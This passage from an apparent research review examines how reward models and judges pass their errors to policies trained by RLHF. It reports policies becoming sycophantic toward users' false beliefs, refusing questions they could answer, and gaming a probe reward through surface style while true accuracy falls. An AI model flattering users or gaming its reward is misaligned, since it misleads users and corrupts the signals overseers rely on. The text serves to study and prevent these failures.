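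The other experiment did leave the desired behaviour out of the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political writing from four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, and labelled each example with its perspective. They then asked for "unbiased" writing. The model gave even-handed responses to 64.8% of paired prompts from opposing sides, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original Llama scored 82.0% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on one-sided writing without labels lowered the score by about 32 points, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that drop. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples, which may have affected the results. Even-handedness is also mostly a matter of values, so this experiment is weaker evidence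 about knowledge than the arithmetic one.

The method changes what the first theorem implies. A model trained this way is still an evaluation simulator, but the prompt determines which evaluator it simulates. If the prompt describes an evaluator that never makes mistakes, and the model understands the description as intended, then simulating that evaluator is the same as answering honestly. The mistakes in the training labels then come from other evaluators, which the model doesn't have to imitate at deployment.

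The impossibility theorem still applies to this method, because the new description is outside the training distributions. One model might take "an evaluator who knows all the relevant facts" to mean someone who knows the truth, while another might take it to mean the most careful evaluator in the training data, including that evaluator's blind spots. Both could earn the highest possible reward in training, so the feedback can't distinguish them. The three failed arithmetic runs aren't examples of this problem, since a model that keeps agreeing when s is below 1 isn't earning the highest reward even in training. The method can still make the honest interpretation more likely if language models already understand such descriptions well from pretraining.

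Neither experiment trained a reward model. To try the method on one, developers could label every preference with how much time the rater had, what evidence the rater saw and whether the rater had medical training. They would then prompt the reward model for the score that a fully informed rater would give. Before relying on that score, they could keep the labels of their best-informed raters out of training, describe those raters in the prompt, and check whether the model predicts their choices in cases where they disagree with everyone else. If it did, it would be drawing on knowledge that its training labels had not rewarded.

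## What a model trained on the score inherits

Training passes only the score from the reward model to the policy. Suppose two reward models both score answer A, which recommends a dangerous drug, at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5, but a probe can detect the danger in only one model's activations. A policy trained on either model will learn to recommend the drug, because the knowledge in one model doesn't change its scores.

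Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for what RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly. The trained policy gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π_base(y) × exp(βr(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability before training, r(y) is the score, and β is the weight training gives the score relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. The score is the only information about the evaluator in the formula. If the policy initially produces A and B equally often and β is 1, the 1.5-point difference makes A about 4.5 times as likely as B, so the policy produces A 82% of the time. With β at 2, it produces A 95% of the time.

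### From a reward gap to a more sycophantic policy

Shapira and colleagues used this formula to work out when RLHF makes a policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the policy's answers that agree with the user before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

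p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀)

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose 30% of answers agree at first, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1, and agreement rises to 54%. If 1% of answers had agreed at first, agreement would have risen to 2.7%. A policy that rarely agrees with false beliefs is therefore partly protected from a biased reward.

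When β is small, the direction of change depends on the *mean reward gap*, the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections all score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −1, and the tenth scores 4. The mean gap is −0.5, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. But with β at 1, m₁ is about 5.8, and agreement increases.

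Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. If 30% of answers agree and each of those scores higher than every correction, the system picks an agreeing answer unless all N candidates are corrections. With 4 candidates it picks an agreeing answer 76% of the time, and with 16 it almost always does.

To find out how common positive gaps are, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The model wrote these answers under instructions to agree or correct, so they may differ from what a policy would write without such instructions.

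When the reward model chose among N ordinary answers, the sign of the gap predicted how sycophancy changed as N grew. Sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative gap. The gap came from answers by a different language model, so the prediction didn't depend on scoring the same answers twice. A policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

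### How raters create the gap

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean reward gap is positive when raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. The *log-odds* of a choice is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of making it to the probability of not making it. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can make the gap negative even if agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the gap is slightly negative.

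Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find agreement more supportive, which would be a value error if the developers' standard puts accuracy first. Or the rater may share the user's misconception, which is an epistemic error. Either way, the policy becomes more agreeable, but better-informed raters would correct only the epistemic error. The researchers conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Developers could test this by having other people rate the same answers.

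### Refusing the capitals of former states

The formula treats each prompt separately, but training a network on some prompts also changes how it answers others. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a grader's errors affect a policy's answers to questions it never saw in training. In 814 runs, they trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above one half.

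The graders included an answer key and several judges of about the same size as the policies. These judges received a question and an answer, but no reference, and gave a probability that the answer was correct. None was a reward model with a numerical head.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained on its verdicts learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's cut-off until it accepted only 50% or 35% of those answers. At the 35% setting, the Qwen judge accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability above 0.98. It assigned 0.96 to "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, so this correct answer received no reward. The judge's output already expressed this knowledge before the cut-off discarded it, so no probe is needed to find it.

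The researchers then asked for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. The table shows how often each trained policy responded "I don't know" to questions about former states that it had answered correctly before training. It also gives the reward on other new questions, recomputed with the true answers, where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" earns 50.

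| Grader used in training | True reward: Qwen / Llama policy | Known former-state capitals refused: Qwen / Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 65.3 / 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 / 83.7 | 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, cut-off 0.5 | 65.5 / 81.7 | 0% / 0% |
| Same judge, accepting 50% | 70.4 / 74.3 | 15% / 88% |
| Same judge, accepting 35% | 66.9 / 69.0 | 82% / 98% |

Judges from four laboratories gave similar results at the 35% setting. Llama policies refused 89–98% of the former-state capitals they had known, but only 1–6% of the present-day ones. Strictness explains part of this. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until policies trained on it refused as often overall as the judge-trained ones, the Llama policies trained on the key refused 50% of the former-state capitals.

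The policies separated the two kinds of question more sharply than their judges did. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama policy trained on its verdicts refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. This may be because "I don't know" gets the same reward as an answer with a 50% chance of acceptance. The judge accepted 16% of the former-state answers and 54% of the present-day ones, so a policy that can't predict its verdicts on individual answers gets the most reward by refusing every former-state question and answering every present-day one.

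Very few training examples were responsible. Llama answered 12 former-state questions correctly in training, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of them. To test their influence, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on these 12 answers. With none rejected, the Llama policy refused to name 31% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known. With four rejected it refused 85%, and with all 12 it refused 97%. This is strong evidence that the rejections caused the refusals, because the other training verdicts stayed the same.

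Training left the Llama policies with knowledge of the capitals that they no longer used. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policies trained on the four judges gave the right capital for 95% of the former states whose capitals they had refused to give.

Standard measurements did not reveal the problem. Policies trained on judges refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and policies trained on equally strict random rejections refused 26.6, but the judge-trained policies' refusals were concentrated in particular categories. A similar loss occurred on questions about which country something is in. Among those that Llama had answered correctly almost every time, policies trained on judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after training on random rejections and 3% after training on the answer key.

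### When judges share a blind spot

Combining judges didn't prevent the loss, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When any one judge rejected a right answer to a question from the dataset that included the capitals, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Strict judges will overlap somewhat by chance. If four judges each rejected a random half of the right answers, the figure would be 50%. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers, and the policies trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

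*Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies policies trained on rubric scores, likewise concludes that combining judges reduces individual biases but not shared ones. It also warns about discarding answers on which judges disagree, because one judge may have correctly spotted a safety problem that the others missed. A vote could also discard that judge's knowledge.

### How little a grader's knowledge adds

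A judge's errors about individual answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised the rewarded mistakes without learning a general habit from them.

Little of the grader's correct knowledge about individual answers passed to the trained policy either, and overall it corrected about one answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained one, which sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" where they agreed least. The rule refused as many questions as the trained policy did. The policy trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. The policy trained with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the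 judge scored 0.3 points above it, and the one whose judge saw the reference answers scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

The policies' own answers could also be used to grade them. For each training question, the researchers sampled the untrained policy 32 times and rewarded the answer that at least 20 samples agreed on. If there was no such answer, they rewarded only "I don't know". The resulting policies averaged 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key, and refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. In one of six combinations of policy and dataset, the policy was overconfident and the threshold of 20 was too low, so developers need some labelled questions to set the threshold.

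In this setting, getting a judge to use more of what it knows about individual facts would have done little for the policy on new questions, while correcting its error about one category would have helped a great deal. Recall may be an especially hard case, though, because learning that Belgrade was the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help anyone work out another state's capital, whereas learning to check a sum helps with other sums. The training also updated only a small set of added weights and strongly penalised drift from the original model. Yue and Vance didn't establish whether blind spots spread the same way when policies write longer answers.

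### Selecting answers with internal signals

If a probe reads useful information that the score leaves out, developers can use the probe to choose among finished answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a scorer, SWIFT, in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*. SWIFT reads the activations of the policy, the model that wrote the answers, so any knowledge it recovers comes from the policy rather than from a separate evaluator.

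For each token t, SWIFT computes a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1, both from linear functions of the activations in all layers. The score of the whole answer is

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

If an answer has two tokens, with rewards of 2 and −3 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 1.5. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight answers per question, each labelled only as correct or incorrect.

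On the maths dataset MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 47.2% of problems with a single answer. With SWIFT choosing among 64 answers, it solved 62.6%, compared with 53.4% for the best conventional reward model tested. Averaged over three policies and three numbers of candidate answers, SWIFT reached 57.5% and the best conventional reward model 52.9%. SWIFT had the advantage of training on each policy's own answers to problems from the same dataset. One of the conventional reward models received similar extra training but averaged only 51.1%, so that advantage probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

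Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did read a probe from the reward model itself. They trained it on labelled examples to produce a sycophancy score S, then subtracted this from the ordinary reward R:

R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across answers to the same prompt. For example, if the standard deviation of R is 2 and that of S is 5, λ is 0.3.

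In one test, UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a numerical output, chose among up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems. The test measured how much more positive the chosen feedback was when the user claimed to like the poem than when they claimed to dislike it. As the number of candidates grew, this difference widened under the ordinary reward and narrowed under the penalised reward.

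A user's opinion of a poem is neither true nor false, so the test doesn't show that the probe can tell justified agreement from unjustified agreement. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of the same form, but it applies only when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no greater than m₀. In the earlier example, where agreement rose from 30% to 54%, λ would be 1, which cancels the whole advantage of agreeing. But to apply this penalty, developers have to identify false beliefs as well as agreement, which is the difficulty that Fein and colleagues ran into.

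### What happens when the policy trains against the probe

Training on a probe's output is riskier than selecting with it, because the policy can move far from the examples on which the probe was accurate.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, compared the two uses directly. The policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program could check every solution exactly. A linear probe on the policy's activations detected correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

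They then used the same probe as the only reward. The probe's score and the program's score stayed close for about 30 training steps. After 100 steps, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while the program's score had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. A policy that started from an earlier checkpoint went wrong almost immediately.

The probe had partly learned to detect a style of writing. Before this training, solutions with phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). The policy trained from the earlier checkpoint learned to use this style in every solution, and the correlation dropped to 0.03. One typical output followed the style but used a number that wasn't in the problem. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can be a good selector and a bad reward, because AUROC measures its accuracy only on the kinds of answers used to test it.

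In two variants the policy didn't collapse. In one, the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, so a wrong solution could earn at most 0.1. In the other, they rewarded solutions using the program alone and used the probe only to choose which four of eight solutions the policy learned from. Accuracy rose by 2.8 and 1.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant in their stricter analysis. Both variants need an exact checker, which developers usually lack on the tasks where they would most want a probe.

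Some policies have improved when trained on probe rewards. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023) fitted a truth probe to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and used the probe's output as the reward for training two versions of the chatbot Vicuna. On QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version and from 69.0% to 87.0% for the other. The probe needed 10,000 labelled examples. Unsupervised probes gave rewards too poor to train on, which makes it less likely that a model's beliefs can be found without labels.

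The policies had little opportunity to exploit the probe, because the only acceptable answers were "Yes" and "No". The probe's reward for anything else was close to arbitrary, and some runs drifted towards such outputs. Macijauskas fixed this by giving all such outputs a reward of −1. Every run still broke down eventually for technical reasons, and the reported results come from checkpoints saved earlier. They show that the probe remained useful over several thousand examples, but not that it would remain useful in much longer training.

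In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended text with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Their probes flagged claims that were probably false, and the policy then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores were part of the reward. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web when producing some of the labels, so some of the knowledge in the reward may have come from Gemini.

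The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of the reduction came from monitoring and repairing the text as the policy wrote it. The policy itself made fewer false claims, but this accounted for only 10 of the 58 points. Corrections inserted into the text accounted for 35 points because they also made later claims more accurate, and the repairs themselves accounted for the other 13. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

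This policy may have improved, while Yeung and Ramaswamy's collapsed, because Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the original model's activations throughout training. The policy could change the text that the probes assessed, but not the network that represented it. Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly reloaded the network from the latest version of the policy, so training could also change how the network represented the text. But the experiments also differed in model size, task and the rest of the reward, and a fixed network doesn't stop a policy from learning a style that the probe scores too highly. Repeating Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment with the original network held fixed would isolate the effect of reloading it.

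None of these three training experiments took its probe from a reward model. Papadatos and Freedman did, but they tested it only for selecting answers, not for training a policy. A direct test would train one policy on a reward model's ordinary score and another on that score with a correctness probe added, then check both policies' answers against facts that neither the probe nor the reward model had seen in training.
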